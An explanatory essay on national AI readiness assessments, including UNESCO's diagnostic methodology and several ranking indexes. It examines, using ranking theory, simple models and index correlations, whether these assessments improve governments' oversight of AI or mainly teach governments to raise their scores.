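# Do national AI readiness assessments change how governments oversee AI, or teach them to raise their scores?

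## What national AI readiness assessments are and how they are made

A national AI readiness assessment is a review of how well prepared a country is to use artificial intelligence (AI), govern it, or both. International organisations, research institutes, advocacy groups and consultancies produce these reviews. They assess every country they cover on the same list of items, which can include broadband speeds, university courses, data protection laws, national AI strategies and the agencies that enforce the rules.

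The field is young and has grown fast. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, has published eight editions of its Government AI Readiness Index, and the latest covers 195 countries. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025), who wrote it, report that national governments, the G20 and UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture) use the index as a benchmark. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, rated 30 countries in the first edition of its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* in 2021 (CAIDP, 2025). The 2026 edition rates 90, according to *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* by CAIDP's director, Rotenberg (2026).

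An assessment may or may not improve how a government oversees AI. A minister who learns from one that no agency can inspect the software used to decide welfare claims might set up an agency that can. The minister might also publish an AI strategy that nobody carries out, because a published strategy earns points. This is a form of gaming, which means raising a score without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to measure.

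### Indexes and diagnostics

An index combines many indicators into a single score for each country, and its publisher usually ranks the countries. A diagnostic produces a report on one country, with recommendations but no ranking. The main diagnostic is the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which UNESCO built to help states apply its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.

Index makers mostly work from outside the governments they assess. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) states that governments had no part in deciding whether their countries appeared in the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI). The GIRAI team picked 135 countries and jurisdictions where it had partners and could find suitable researchers, who then searched public sources in the national languages. UNESCO, by contrast, assesses a state by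 agreement with it, and officials of that state sit on the team that answers the questions.

Assessors outside government see mainly what a government publishes. Iida and colleagues write that their ranking probably understates China's abilities, because Chinese authorities disclose little about their initiatives and data on the use of AI there are hard to get. A team that includes government officials can get unpublished information, but those officials have a stake in how their own ministry is rated.

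Indexes and diagnostics also draw on each other. UNESCO's questionnaire uses scores from existing indexes, including the United Nations' E-Participation Index. CAIDP scores governments on whether they are implementing UNESCO's Recommendation, and it treats the spread of RAM exercises as a sign of progress. So a government may be able to improve its standing in an index just by going through a diagnostic, before anyone has acted on the findings.

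### Using AI and overseeing it

Readiness to adopt AI depends mostly on networks, computing power, data, skills and money. Oversight capacity, by contrast, is the legal powers, staff, money, information and independence a state needs to find and correct harmful uses of AI. A country with fast networks and plenty of programmers, whose hospitals, banks and tax office all run AI systems, could do very well on adoption. But if no public body could demand to see how the tax office's system picks people for audit, and no taxpayer could challenge the choice, the country would have almost no oversight of that system.

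Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, found a pattern of this sort in Ireland, Israel and New Zealand. They call such countries "Governance Shortfallers" because AI research and use have moved quickly there while policy frameworks and governance tools have lagged. They assess governance instruments by looking at national strategies, legislation and participation in international bodies, so the label reflects a shortage of written laws and policies, which may or may not go with weaknesses in what officials and firms do in practice. Ireland is also subject to the European Union's AI Act, whatever its own parliament passes.

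The United States is a starker case. Iida and colleagues rank it first in the world and attribute this to its private companies, research institutions and computing infrastructure. Rotenberg reports that CAIDP moved it down to the third of five tiers in 2026, after the federal government revoked an executive order on AI and pulled back from international commitments. State laws may have kept it from falling further, Whitford (2026) reported in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*.

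CAIDP uses twelve metrics to rate how far a country's AI policies agree with democratic values, so its tiers don't measure oversight capacity either. Four of the metrics record whether the government has endorsed an international text, and only one concerns an independent agency for AI. One of those texts is the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which CAIDP campaigned for.

### The main assessments

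The seven main assessments differ first in what they are designed to measure. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) AI Preparedness Index scores economies on their readiness to adopt AI, according to Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025). Adeleke and colleagues list regulation as one of the index's areas, alongside digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and economic integration.

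The newest of the seven from an international organisation is the OECD.AI Index, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies, published in February 2026. It is meant to help governments measure their AI capabilities and track how far they have implemented the OECD's Recommendation on AI (OECD, 2026). The Recommendation's five parts for governments cover research investment, an inclusive environment for AI, governance and policy, skills and the labour market, and international co-operation.

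| Assessment | Producer | Coverage | Question | Data | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) | UNESCO | Over 70 countries in 2025 | What does a state lack to apply the 2021 Recommendation? | Answers from a national team, plus public datasets | No |
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | Iida and colleagues at Oxford Insights | 195 countries | How far can a government harness AI to benefit the public? | 69 indicators compiled by the firm's researchers | Yes |
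| AI Preparedness Index | IMF | 174 economies | How prepared is an economy to adopt AI? | Existing international statistics | Comparable scores |
| Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) 2026 | Adeleke and colleagues for the Global Center on AI Governance | 135 countries and jurisdictions | Is the country putting AI governance based on human rights in place? | Survey by researchers in each country, plus existing statistics | Yes |
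| AGILE Index 2025 | Zeng and colleagues at Chinese research institutes | 40 countries | Does governance keep up with AI development? | Policy documents, research output, records of AI incidents | Yes |
| OECD.AI Index 2026 | OECD | OECD member countries | How far has the government implemented the OECD Recommendation? | 28 indicators, some existing and some new | Comparable scores |
| AI and Democratic Values Index 2026 | Rotenberg and others at CAIDP | 90 countries | Do AI policies and practices agree with democratic values? | Legal texts and official documents, scored on 12 metrics | Yes, in five tiers |

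Governance is only a small part of several of these assessments. It is one of the headings in the IMF's and one of five in the OECD's. Iida and colleagues make it one of six, alongside policy capacity, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience, but they put the monitoring of new safety and security risks under resilience. A government can therefore score well overall because of its data centres and software industry. GIRAI and the AI and Democratic Values Index deal most directly with oversight, since both concentrate on how states govern AI.

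What an assessment measures can also change from one year to the next, even if its title stays the same. Until 2024, Oxford Insights asked how ready a government was to implement AI in public services. In 2025 it switched to the broader question of how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, and built a new framework. China rose from 23rd to 8th that year. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of Chinese strength, and they may be right, but a new framework can change a country's rank even if nothing in the country has changed. Adeleke and colleagues also revised their method, in 2026, but they warn readers not to compare overall GIRAI scores across its two editions.

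A producer turns indicators into a score by putting them on a common scale, weighting them and averaging them. Suppose the share of people online runs from 20 per cent in the lowest country to 100 per cent in the highest. A country at 60 per cent gets (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) × 100 = 50 points. The producer repeats this for the other indicators, sorts them into groups and decides how much each group counts. Adeleke and colleagues give 60 per cent of the weight to government AI policy, 10 per cent to civil society and 30 per cent to background conditions such as the rule of law. A country with 40, 70 and 50 points in those groups would score 0.6 × 40 + 0.1 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 46, before any penalty for its government's documented misuse of AI. The weights are judgments, and averaging lets a high score in one group offset a low score in another. Choices like these are one reason published indexes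 often disagree about the same country.

### Inside UNESCO's methodology

The RAM has no such formula. In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Paragraph 49 committed UNESCO to developing a way for interested states to identify how ready they were to apply the Recommendation. UNESCO's staff drafted the indicators, a group of more than 20 outside experts revised them, and UNESCO launched the RAM in Prague in December 2022. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) contains the full questionnaire and instructions for using it.

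In a submission to a United Nations commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) called the RAM a "diagnostic tool" and said that over 70 countries were implementing it. That figure includes countries still going through the process, so fewer have finished reports.

The questionnaire opens with a few general questions, such as which ministries are responsible for AI governance and who works on their teams. The rest falls into five dimensions:

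- The legal dimension covers AI policy and regulation, data protection, data sharing, public procurement, freedom of information, due process, online safety and the skills of public servants.
- The social and cultural dimension covers equality, public trust, the environment, health and culture, including whether there are enough data to train AI systems in a country's official and indigenous languages.
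- The scientific and educational dimension covers research spending, publications, AI specialists and teaching.
- The economic dimension covers the labour market, business spending on AI services, investment and high-tech exports.
- The technical and infrastructural dimension covers internet access, technical standards, data centres and the quality of official statistics.

UNESCO asks three types of question under these headings. Some need only a yes or a no, such as whether the country has signed the international Open Data Charter. Others call for a description, for example of the main challenges in developing AI regulation, usually with links to the relevant documents. The rest ask for numbers, which range from the share of the population with electricity and the distance in kilometres to the nearest data centre to the number of AI ethics conferences and Kaggle grandmasters per head (Kaggle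 is a website for data science competitions, and grandmaster is its top grade). Staff can fill in many of the numbers beforehand from public datasets, and the country may then update the figures.

The questions on national AI strategies show the method at its best. A team first reports whether the country has a strategy and, if not, whether other legislation serves some of the same purposes. It then answers ten more questions, including "Does the AI strategy or equivalent include budgetary allocations for the measures it recommends?" and "Has the efficacy of the national AI strategy been assessed?" UNESCO also asks whether the strategy has a detailed implementation plan, whether a particular body leads the work, whether the drafters consulted academics, businesses and civil society, and whether the text provides for monitoring and evaluation.

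These follow-up questions can help expose box-ticking, the form of gaming in which a government adopts a document or body that an assessment counts but does not make it work. A government with an unfunded strategy can truthfully say that it has a strategy, but the question on budgets makes the lack of funding harder to hide. The questionnaire repeats the efficacy question for data protection law, procurement rules, digital health policy and much else. In its guidance, UNESCO encourages teams to consider how effective a law is as well as whether it exists.

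What the questions can achieve, though, depends largely on how persistently the people filling in the form seek answers. The questionnaire awards no points, so a government loses none by simply answering "no" on efficacy. The questionnaire also sets no standard for a proper evaluation. UNESCO lets teams leave some questions unanswered, provided they give enough information to cover every category.

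UNESCO's annex on the process describes how an assessment is organised, though field offices may adapt the plan to local circumstances and budgets. UNESCO's offices select a country, or a member state asks to take part. Staff then seek high-level political support, so that ministries will co-operate, and at the same time form a national team. Ideally, the team includes a UNESCO specialist, someone from the country's UNESCO commission, a contact from the ministry in charge of AI or digital policy, people from other ministries, academics, and representatives of civil society and the private sector. A local consultant or research organisation can co-ordinate the team and compile its answers.

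The work begins with a public launch event, where senior politicians declare their support, UNESCO trains the team, and participants agree on a plan with milestones. Halfway through, participants at a workshop review which answers are still missing. UNESCO notes that the team may then have to go back to senior officials to get data that ministries have been slow to provide. At a closing workshop, the team presents a draft report to a wider group and collects comments, and UNESCO introduces a companion tool for judging the ethical impact of particular AI systems. The final country report then appears on UNESCO's online observatory.

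The report describes where the country stands on each dimension. The examples in UNESCO's 2025 submission suggest that the findings can be quite specific. In Chile, the assessment found poor co-ordination between ministries on data quality and large gaps in knowledge about how to govern technology in the public sector, both of which bear directly on whether the state can oversee AI. In Kenya, it found that 17 per cent of people in rural areas had internet connections, compared with 44 per cent in towns, and that most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. These findings are mainly about who gets to use AI.

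The report comes with a roadmap, a plan of which institutions to build or strengthen. UNESCO draws it up in consultation with the government, and it is supposed to reflect the country's own priorities. This makes ministers more likely to accept the advice, and perhaps makes the roadmap less likely to include advice they don't want. The process is meant to repeat, and member states may ask UNESCO to assess them again and track their progress on the roadmap, but the plan does not oblige them to.

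UNESCO is a little ambivalent about rankings. It says that "the aim of this exercise is not to rank countries against each other", and that it hopes for dialogue and shared good practice. Yet in the preceding paragraph it says that one of its goals is for the evidence in an assessment to give governments a reason to do more about AI policy, and that it might compare countries on specific topics so that they can learn from one another. UNESCO can consistently want comparison without a league table, but comparison motivates governments partly because they care how they look beside their neighbours. A government that cares about appearances can respond to a published country report much as it would to a rank.

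### The parts of oversight capacity

UNESCO uses "capacity" broadly to include skilled people, infrastructure, policies, regulations and the ability to assess AI systems. Oversight capacity is narrower. To see its parts, suppose a welfare agency buys a system that flags benefit claims as suspicious, and the system wrongly flags thousands of people.

Somebody in the state needs the legal power to have an AI system inspected, order the agency to stop using it, and secure a remedy for the people it harmed. UNESCO's questionnaire covers part of this well, with one item on laws that provide for monitoring, redress and remedy when AI causes harm, and another on whether regulators or courts can request information about how AI systems work internally.

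The power to request information is of little use to a regulator that doesn't know a system exists, so regulators also need information from registers of government software, complaints, audits or incident reports. UNESCO asks whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services, and GIRAI has an indicator for public disclosure of the algorithmic systems that governments use.

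The questionnaire includes little about the staff who would oversee AI. Under public sector capacity, UNESCO asks only about programmes to improve digital skills and whether they are mandatory for new employees. The general question on ministries may reveal who works on AI governance, but no question covers how many inspectors a regulator employs or whether any of them can test an AI model. Another question is whether the measures in a national strategy have a budget. A country can answer "yes" even if the money goes to research grants and start-up subsidies and its regulator gets none.

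Independence is the hardest part to establish from documents. The regulator in the example would have to find fault with another arm of the same government, perhaps one run by a more powerful minister. Its independence depends on who appoints and dismisses its head, who sets its budget and whether it may publish its findings without permission. CAIDP has a metric for an independent AI agency. UNESCO asks whether a country has a data protection authority and what its mandate is, but not whether that authority is free to act against the government.

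In an average, a high score on one group of indicators can offset a low score on another, but strength in one part of oversight capacity does not make up for weakness in another. A regulator with wide powers and no staff will not find a faulty system, and a well-staffed one that answers to the welfare minister may find it and not report it. Inspections carried out, systems changed or withdrawn, and people compensated are better evidence of oversight capacity because they show it in use.

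## Theories of how being scored changes a government

*Governance by other Means* (Kelley and Simmons, 2021) treats rankings as a way for international organisations to govern without legal directives, at a time when many states resist formal international authority. Producers of AI assessments cannot order a government to hire an inspector, so their assessments change oversight only if people in or around the government react to them. Social scientists call a change in behaviour caused by being measured "reactivity", and it can be useful or harmful.

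Researchers disagree about whether being scored leads governments to improve their oversight or only to raise their scores. Some political scientists have described how a score can push a reluctant government to reform, while sociologists, psychologists and economists have explained how pressure to raise a score makes it a less reliable measure. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a score can only distort a government's behavior if the government responds to it.

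### How a score puts pressure on a government

*Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015), an earlier article by the same two political scientists, gives the most developed account of the useful kind. It examines how the United States uses an annual report with country ratings to press other states to act against human trafficking, and describes three paths from a published rating to a change of policy.

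One theory is that ratings change a government through domestic politics. A bad rating gives campaign groups and businesses a simple fact to use against ministers, and a good one helps a government keep its supporters. Ministers may even review a policy before the rating comes out, to avoid public criticism. These effects depend on somebody in the country already caring about the subject. Where no newspaper, union or rights group follows how the state uses algorithms, a low mark for AI oversight will probably go unnoticed.

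Ratings can also influence policy by embarrassing individual officials. Kelley and Simmons suggest that the World Wildlife Fund's ecological footprint index might embarrass environment ministers in particular, and an embarrassed minister may change policy before the next round of grading. This can work even if the rater has no power over the country, but officials have to care about the rater's opinion, and it has to be clear who is responsible for the result. Responsibility for AI readiness can be hard to assign, because an overall score can cover broadband, universities, start-ups and data protection law, which several ministries handle. If a low score embarrasses anyone, it may well be the digital minister, who is likely to care more about getting AI into use than about inspecting it.

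Finally, a score can change a government by influencing investors, aid donors and other governments. Credit rating agencies control few resources, yet their ratings can cause upheaval in capital markets. When Kelley and Simmons wrote, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, was using 17 indicators from outside bodies and gave aid only to countries that scored above the median. This kind of pressure works only if those who control the money find the rating credible.

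For market pressure to work, investors must also want what the rating measures. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) studied the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index in *The Power of Ranking*. The Bank used the index to press governments to cut regulation, which investors had an obvious reason to want. Investors have less reason to reward strict AI oversight, and a company choosing where to build a data centre might prefer the country with the weaker regulator. Market pressure could then improve a country's infrastructure and skills while making its government more reluctant to inspect companies.

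Kelley and Simmons attribute the advantage of scores over written reports mostly to attention. A reader can scan a column of scores in seconds, whereas the reports behind it might take weeks to read. People also soon treat the average score as the standard a country should meet. A publisher can strengthen the effect with a blacklist or a watch list, which draws a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable performance. But the rater's standing matters in every case. Kelley and Simmons remark that a competitiveness index from Switzerland carries more weight than a similar index made by Russians, because the Swiss have far more credibility on that subject.

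Doshi and colleagues add that when a ranking is public, everyone knows that others have seen it. A minister can ignore a poor assessment in a private letter, but knows that investors, voters and other governments have seen a public ranking. In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced that he wanted his country to be in the top ten for ease of doing business by 2010, a goal that depended on how other countries did. The World Bank had first published the data without ranks. Its staff argued in 2005 for a single rank because politicians and journalists would understand it easily, and because "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

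The comparison also has to be repeated. In the *Introduction* (2019) to the group of articles that includes *The Power of Ranking*, Kelley and Simmons identify repeated comparison as the most important source of an indicator's influence, because it keeps a government worrying about its reputation. An annual ranking gives a minister a reason to fix something before the next edition and lets critics check whether anything changed, whereas a one-off ranking embarrasses a minister only briefly. This works only if the publisher keeps the method stable enough for scores to be compared between editions, which several of the AI indexes have not done.

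Officials are often divided, with some wanting reform and others blocking it, and Doshi and colleagues point out that a ranking can help the reformers. It gives them outside backing against politicians who profit from existing rules and monopolies that fear competition. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, copied the World Bank's tactics to press officials around the country to do better. A data protection commissioner could similarly cite a poor AI score to argue for more staff when the finance ministry is writing the budget. This is perhaps the most plausible way an index could improve oversight, since it requires only an official who wants reform and a score relevant to the problem that official wants to fix.

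### What remains for a diagnostic

UNESCO gave up much of this pressure when it decided not to rank countries. Investors have no score by which to compare countries, so market pressure is weak. But a donor can read a country report and fund something in the roadmap, which may help a regulator more than general worry about the country's rank would.

Concern for their reputations gives officials less reason to respond to an assessment than to a ranking. A report may criticise a ministry, and people from other ministries hear the criticism at the closing workshop. But officials help write the report, and no further assessment is scheduled, because each country decides whether to ask for another.

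Domestic critics are better placed to press a government for change. A rights group can do more with a finding that ministries fail to co-ordinate on data than with a six-place drop in the ranking, because from the finding it knows whom to blame and what to demand. This works only if the group knows the report exists and the report contains criticism the government would prefer to avoid.

A diagnostic may also work by teaching, which requires no ranking. *Bad science* (Broome, Homolar and Kranke, 2017) draws on research into how international organisations teach norms and so bring officials in different countries to define a problem in the same way. Officials who spend months answering UNESCO's questions may learn that nobody keeps a list of the algorithms their government uses, and may come to see that as a fault. Kelley and Simmons make the related point that monitoring can lead officials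 to search their records, assign staff to collect data and make contacts in private firms. Information is part of oversight capacity, so this would be a small gain even if nobody read the report. The gain lasts only if the people who learned something stay in their posts and have some say over budgets or rules. If a consultant compiles most of the answers, the consultant may learn more than the officials do.

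Broome and colleagues object that benchmarks present contested political values as facts and divide states into "ideal" and "pathological" cases. One of their two examples is an OECD index of restrictions on foreign investment, which scores countries without ranking them, so the objection isn't limited to rankings. The same worry applies to questionnaires. UNESCO's has no question on the number of inspectors, so officials who learn what AI governance is from the form may overlook inspectors too.

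### How pressure spoils a score

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder developed the idea of reactivity by studying US law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. They describe two mechanisms. The first is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on one scale. It leads a dean who used to think about what kind of lawyers the school trained to think instead about the gap between its score and a rival's. The second is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a ranking and so make it come true. From 1996 to 2003, a school's rank affected both applicants' choices and the school's own admissions decisions. A school could drop in rank because of a small, statistically random difference and then attract weaker applicants the next year, which would make the lower rank accurate.

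Law schools responded by moving money and effort towards whatever the magazine counted. Some worked out targets for the test scores and grades of each new class. Two other tactics did nothing to improve the teaching of law. Many schools recruited second-year students from other schools, because those students' entrance grades did not count in the ranking. Schools also advertised their professors' achievements to the people who filled in the magazine's reputation survey.

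Commensuration applies to governments better than the self-fulfilling prophecy does. A high readiness rank might attract AI companies and so raise a country's later scores for investment and skills. Oversight scores do not reinforce themselves this way, because a good score does not attract inspectors. A government could drift from its published position on oversight for years before anyone noticed.

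The psychologist Campbell (1976) described the danger more generally in two well-known laws, which he called pessimistic. The more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He proposed these laws in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, which discusses how to evaluate American social programmes, even though he wanted more measurement of those programmes.

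Campbell used police work to illustrate how pressure to improve a number can both falsify the number and damage the work it measures. Some American police departments were under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could falsify the rate by not recording complaints, or by waiting to record them until they had solved the crime. They could also raise it by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other burglaries, which damaged justice itself because the burglar had probably not committed some of them. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously.

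Campbell's comparison of Chicago's vote count with its census poses a bigger problem for the case for rankings. People trusted the census more, even though the vote count was protected by elaborate precautions and the census by few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. Kelley and Simmons argue that a score gains influence when aid, investment or a minister's reputation depends on it, but on Campbell's account people start to fake scores under those same conditions. An index that nobody cares about may therefore be quite accurate but have no effect on what governments do.

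Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy. Central banks in the 1970s set targets for the money supply because it had moved fairly predictably with the rest of the economy. In an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls being struck that such relationships broke down worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets, though the oil shock, inflation and a property boom and bust might have weakened them anyway. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he joked about a law that "any observed statistical regularity" will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later and more sweeping paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

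Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law is about regularities that are real but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Suppose that, before anyone ranked countries on AI, most governments that published AI strategies also had competent regulators, because only governments that took the subject seriously bothered with either. A strategy would then have been a fair sign of a regulator. Once strategies earn points, governments with no regulator publish them too, and a strategy is no longer a good sign of one. This happens without anyone lying or oversight getting worse. Campbell's second law adds the possibility that oversight does get worse, for example because a ministry takes people off inspections to write the strategy.

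### Copied institutions

The development researchers Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for the way a government can, without much cynicism, come to look more capable than it is. The idea comes partly from biology, where a harmless snake may escape predators because it looks like a venomous one. A weak state can likewise win approval by copying the laws, agencies and organisation charts of strong states. Donors and assessors can easily see the copy, but finding out whether it works takes time and local knowledge.

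A government might set up an AI authority modelled on a European one, with the same name, risk categories and board size, but with only eight staff and no laboratory. Its officials may sincerely believe that they have done what successful countries do. This kind of copying differs from box-ticking only in that nobody set out to raise a score, and an assessor looking at documents could hardly tell the two apart. Broome and colleagues identify a reason why benchmarks might encourage it. States differ greatly in their ability to carry out policy, and designers of benchmarks tend to gloss over this when they hold every country to one model. A state that can pass the law but can't staff the agency can copy only the model's outward form.

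An institution that exists mostly on paper may still become effective later, since most agencies start small. After a scandal over a welfare algorithm, for example, a parliament can give an existing authority more money in the next budget, while a country without one has to draft a law first. A statute passed for show can still give citizens the right to complain and require judges to hear their cases.

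For this to happen, the copied law must contain powers that people outside the ministry can use, and there must be lawyers, journalists or opposition politicians who want to use them. The agency must get money and trained staff before the public decides it is useless. Its existence must also not satisfy the demand that led to its creation. If the minister can answer every question about AI by pointing to the agency, founding it may have delayed reform. Pritchett and his colleagues also warn that governments can overload a young institution, so that it fails at tasks it might have managed ten years later. The reply is therefore a claim about particular countries, and checking it requires following their agencies for years after they launch.

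### A ministry with ten units of staff time

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If the employer pays a large bonus for the measurable tasks, the worker neglects the others. For instance, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may stop teaching what the test leaves out. In such cases, the employer may do better to pay a flat wage.

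An invented example shows how the same problem could arise in a ministry. The ministry has ten units of staff time for AI governance, which it can spend on documents or inspectors. Each unit spent on documents earns 6 index points and produces 1 unit of oversight, since written rules have some value. Each unit spent on inspectors earns 2 points and produces 5 units of oversight.

| Use of staff time | Index points | Units of oversight |
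|---|---|---|
| Ten units on documents | 60 | 10 |
| Five on each | 40 | 30 |
| Ten units on inspectors | 20 | 50 |

A ministry that wants only points spends everything on documents. It gets 60 points and 10 units of oversight, when it could have had 20 points and 50 units of oversight.

Now suppose the ministry also values each unit of oversight as much as *v* index points. A unit of time spent on documents is then worth 6 + *v*, and a unit spent on inspectors is worth 2 + 5*v*. The ministry switches to inspectors when 2 + 5*v* > 6 + *v*, which simplifies to *v* > 1, meaning that it values a unit of oversight at more than one index point.

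The effect of introducing the index depends on how much the ministry already valued oversight. A ministry that doesn't value it at all would do no work on AI governance without the index, so the index raises its oversight from 0 to 10 units. The index reduces oversight most in a ministry that values it a little, say at half an index point per unit. Without the index, that ministry would hire inspectors, who produce five times as much oversight as documents, and it would reach 50 units. With the index, a unit of time is worth 6.5 points if spent on documents and 4.5 if spent on inspectors, so the ministry moves everyone to documents and oversight falls to 10. A ministry that values a unit of oversight at more than a point hires inspectors either way.

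An index producer could also send auditors to check whether anyone carries out the commitments in the documents. Suppose the auditors void the points for an unsupported document with probability *p*. A unit of time on documents then earns 6(1 − *p*) points on average. A ministry that wants only points does better with inspectors when 6(1 − *p*) < 2, that is, when *p* is above two thirds. A producer covering more than a hundred countries from published sources would find that rate hard to reach.

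However, audits can reduce how much a ministry must value oversight for its own sake before it switches. With both in the model, the ministry switches when *v* > 1 − 1.5*p*. If auditors catch one unsupported document in three, a ministry needs to value oversight at only half a point instead of a whole one. Campbell's paper gives some support for such checks. A school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to their pupils' gains in test scores, and an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught the answers to questions on the final test.

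The producer might instead award more points for inspectors. In the example, it would have to award more than 6 points per unit of staff time. It would also need a way to count only the inspectors who actually inspect, because ministries could otherwise give the title to anyone.

A diagnostic awards no points for either activity, so in the model the ministry follows its own values. If *v* is zero, the report changes nothing. But teaching a minister what a faulty system does to people might raise *v*, and even a small increase matters when the ministry has no points to gain by acting otherwise.

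The model is crude. Each extra unit of time is as productive as the last, so the ministry always spends all its time on either documents or inspections. In practice, inspectors also need a law that lets them enter a building, so a sensible ministry would spend some time on documents whatever the index rewarded.

### Telling the theories apart

Most of these theories predict that a country's score will rise, so a rise does little to show which theory is right. They differ on what happens to work that the assessment doesn't count, and on where and when change should appear.

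| Account | Items the assessment counts | Inspections, corrections and other uncounted work | Where and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social pressure | Improve | Improve too | After publication, where critics are active and officials respect the rater |
| Goodhart's and Campbell's laws | Improve | Stay the same or get worse | Once money or reputation depends on the score |
| Isomorphic mimicry | Grow more like those of admired states | Stay the same for years | Where the state is weak and wants outside approval |
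| Copied forms that gain substance | Improve first | Improve some years later | Where courts, budgets and critics put the new powers to use |
| Teaching by a diagnostic | May not change | Improve where the report found gaps | Where the officials who took part keep their posts |

Goodhart's law also implies that scores from before an index became influential should predict later performance better than scores from after it did. A statistician could test this without fieldwork. If the scores remain equally predictive, governments are probably either improving what the index is meant to measure or ignoring the index.

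Changes in an index's method can also help show why a government acted. If the index stops counting whether a country has an AI committee, a government that kept one only for the points may let it stop meeting, while a government that had come to value the committee would keep it going. If a government passes a law just before an index's cut-off date and the law's regulator is still unfunded three years later, the government was more likely seeking points than better oversight. If it was already drafting the law before anyone assessed it, the assessment may have had no effect, and the only way to find out is to compare the country with similar ones that had not been assessed.

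## Statistical and textual checks of what the AI indexes measure

If an index awards more points for documents than for inspectors, a ministry that wants only points will put its staff to work on documents. Anyone can check whether an index does this by reading its scoring rules, without knowing ministers' motives. Comparing indexes also helps, because two that disagree about a country may be measuring different things, and raising one score may not raise the other.

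### How far the indexes agree

Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared the scores of seven indexes. Five are mainly about producing or adopting technology: Oxford Insights' index, the IMF's, the Global AI Index of the British media company Tortoise, Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, and the OECD's Going Digital indicators, which cover digital technology generally and are separate from the OECD.AI Index. The average correlation among these five was 47%. When he added AGILE and GIRAI, which deal more with governance, the average fell to 33%.

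A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores move together. To calculate it, a researcher measures how far each country is above or below the average on each index, in standard deviations (roughly, the typical distance from the average), then multiplies each country's two distances and averages the results. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together along a straight line, 0 means they have no straight-line relationship, and a negative correlation means countries with high scores on one index tend to have low scores on the other.

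Levy Yeyati writes correlations as percentages, so his 47% is a correlation of 0.47, not the share of countries on which the indexes agree. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one index that the other accounts for, which is 22% here. If the scores follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, two indexes with a correlation of 0.47 will put a randomly chosen pair of countries in the same order about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The table applies the same calculation to the pairs of indexes Levy Yeyati singles out.

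| Pair of indexes | Correlation | Same order, times in 100 | Most countries the pair can share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 | 88 | 174 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 | 84 | 36 |
| AGILE and IMF | 0.72 | 76 | 40 |
| AGILE and Oxford Insights | 0.50 | 67 | 40 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 | 60 | 36 |
| Tortoise and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 | 52 | 83 |
| GIRAI and Stanford | −0.44 | 35 | 36 |

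Levy Yeyati concludes that the rankings often disagree as much as they agree, and calls this a "measurement paradox" because all the indexes claim to assess the same phenomenon. This understates the agreement between most of the pairs in the table. It is also doubtful that the indexes all claim to assess the same phenomenon, since he explains at length that they have different purposes. Stanford's tool tracks research output and notable AI models, while GIRAI covers policies that protect human rights. Adding AGILE and GIRAI to the other five indexes raises the number of pairs from ten to 21, and the eleven added pairs must average only about 0.20. That is roughly what one would expect if governing AI and building it were different activities.

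The negative correlation means that, among the countries both indexes cover, those that produce the most AI tended to score lower on GIRAI. GIRAI's newer edition, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar gap. It ranks the United States 27th and China 42nd, whereas Levy Yeyati found the United States at or near the top of most lists and China second on Stanford's. Both indexes could be accurate, in which case a strong AI industry is not a sign that the state can oversee it.

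Coverage also affects the correlations. Oxford Insights and the IMF both score well over a hundred countries, from the richest to the poorest, and almost any two measures of development will rank Norway above Chad. Stanford's tool covers only 36 countries, which differ less from one another, so small differences in method matter more and two or three unusual countries can change the correlation substantially. A fairer test would calculate every correlation using only the countries that all seven indexes include.

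Levy Yeyati acknowledges the problem of coverage, and adds that the indexes date from different years and use different scales. The difference in years could well matter, because he used the 2023 edition of Oxford Insights' index, which predates its new framework. The correlation of 0.93 may therefore not hold for the current edition. The difference in scales cannot affect the result in the way he suggests, because converting scores from 0–1 to 0–100 leaves a correlation unchanged.

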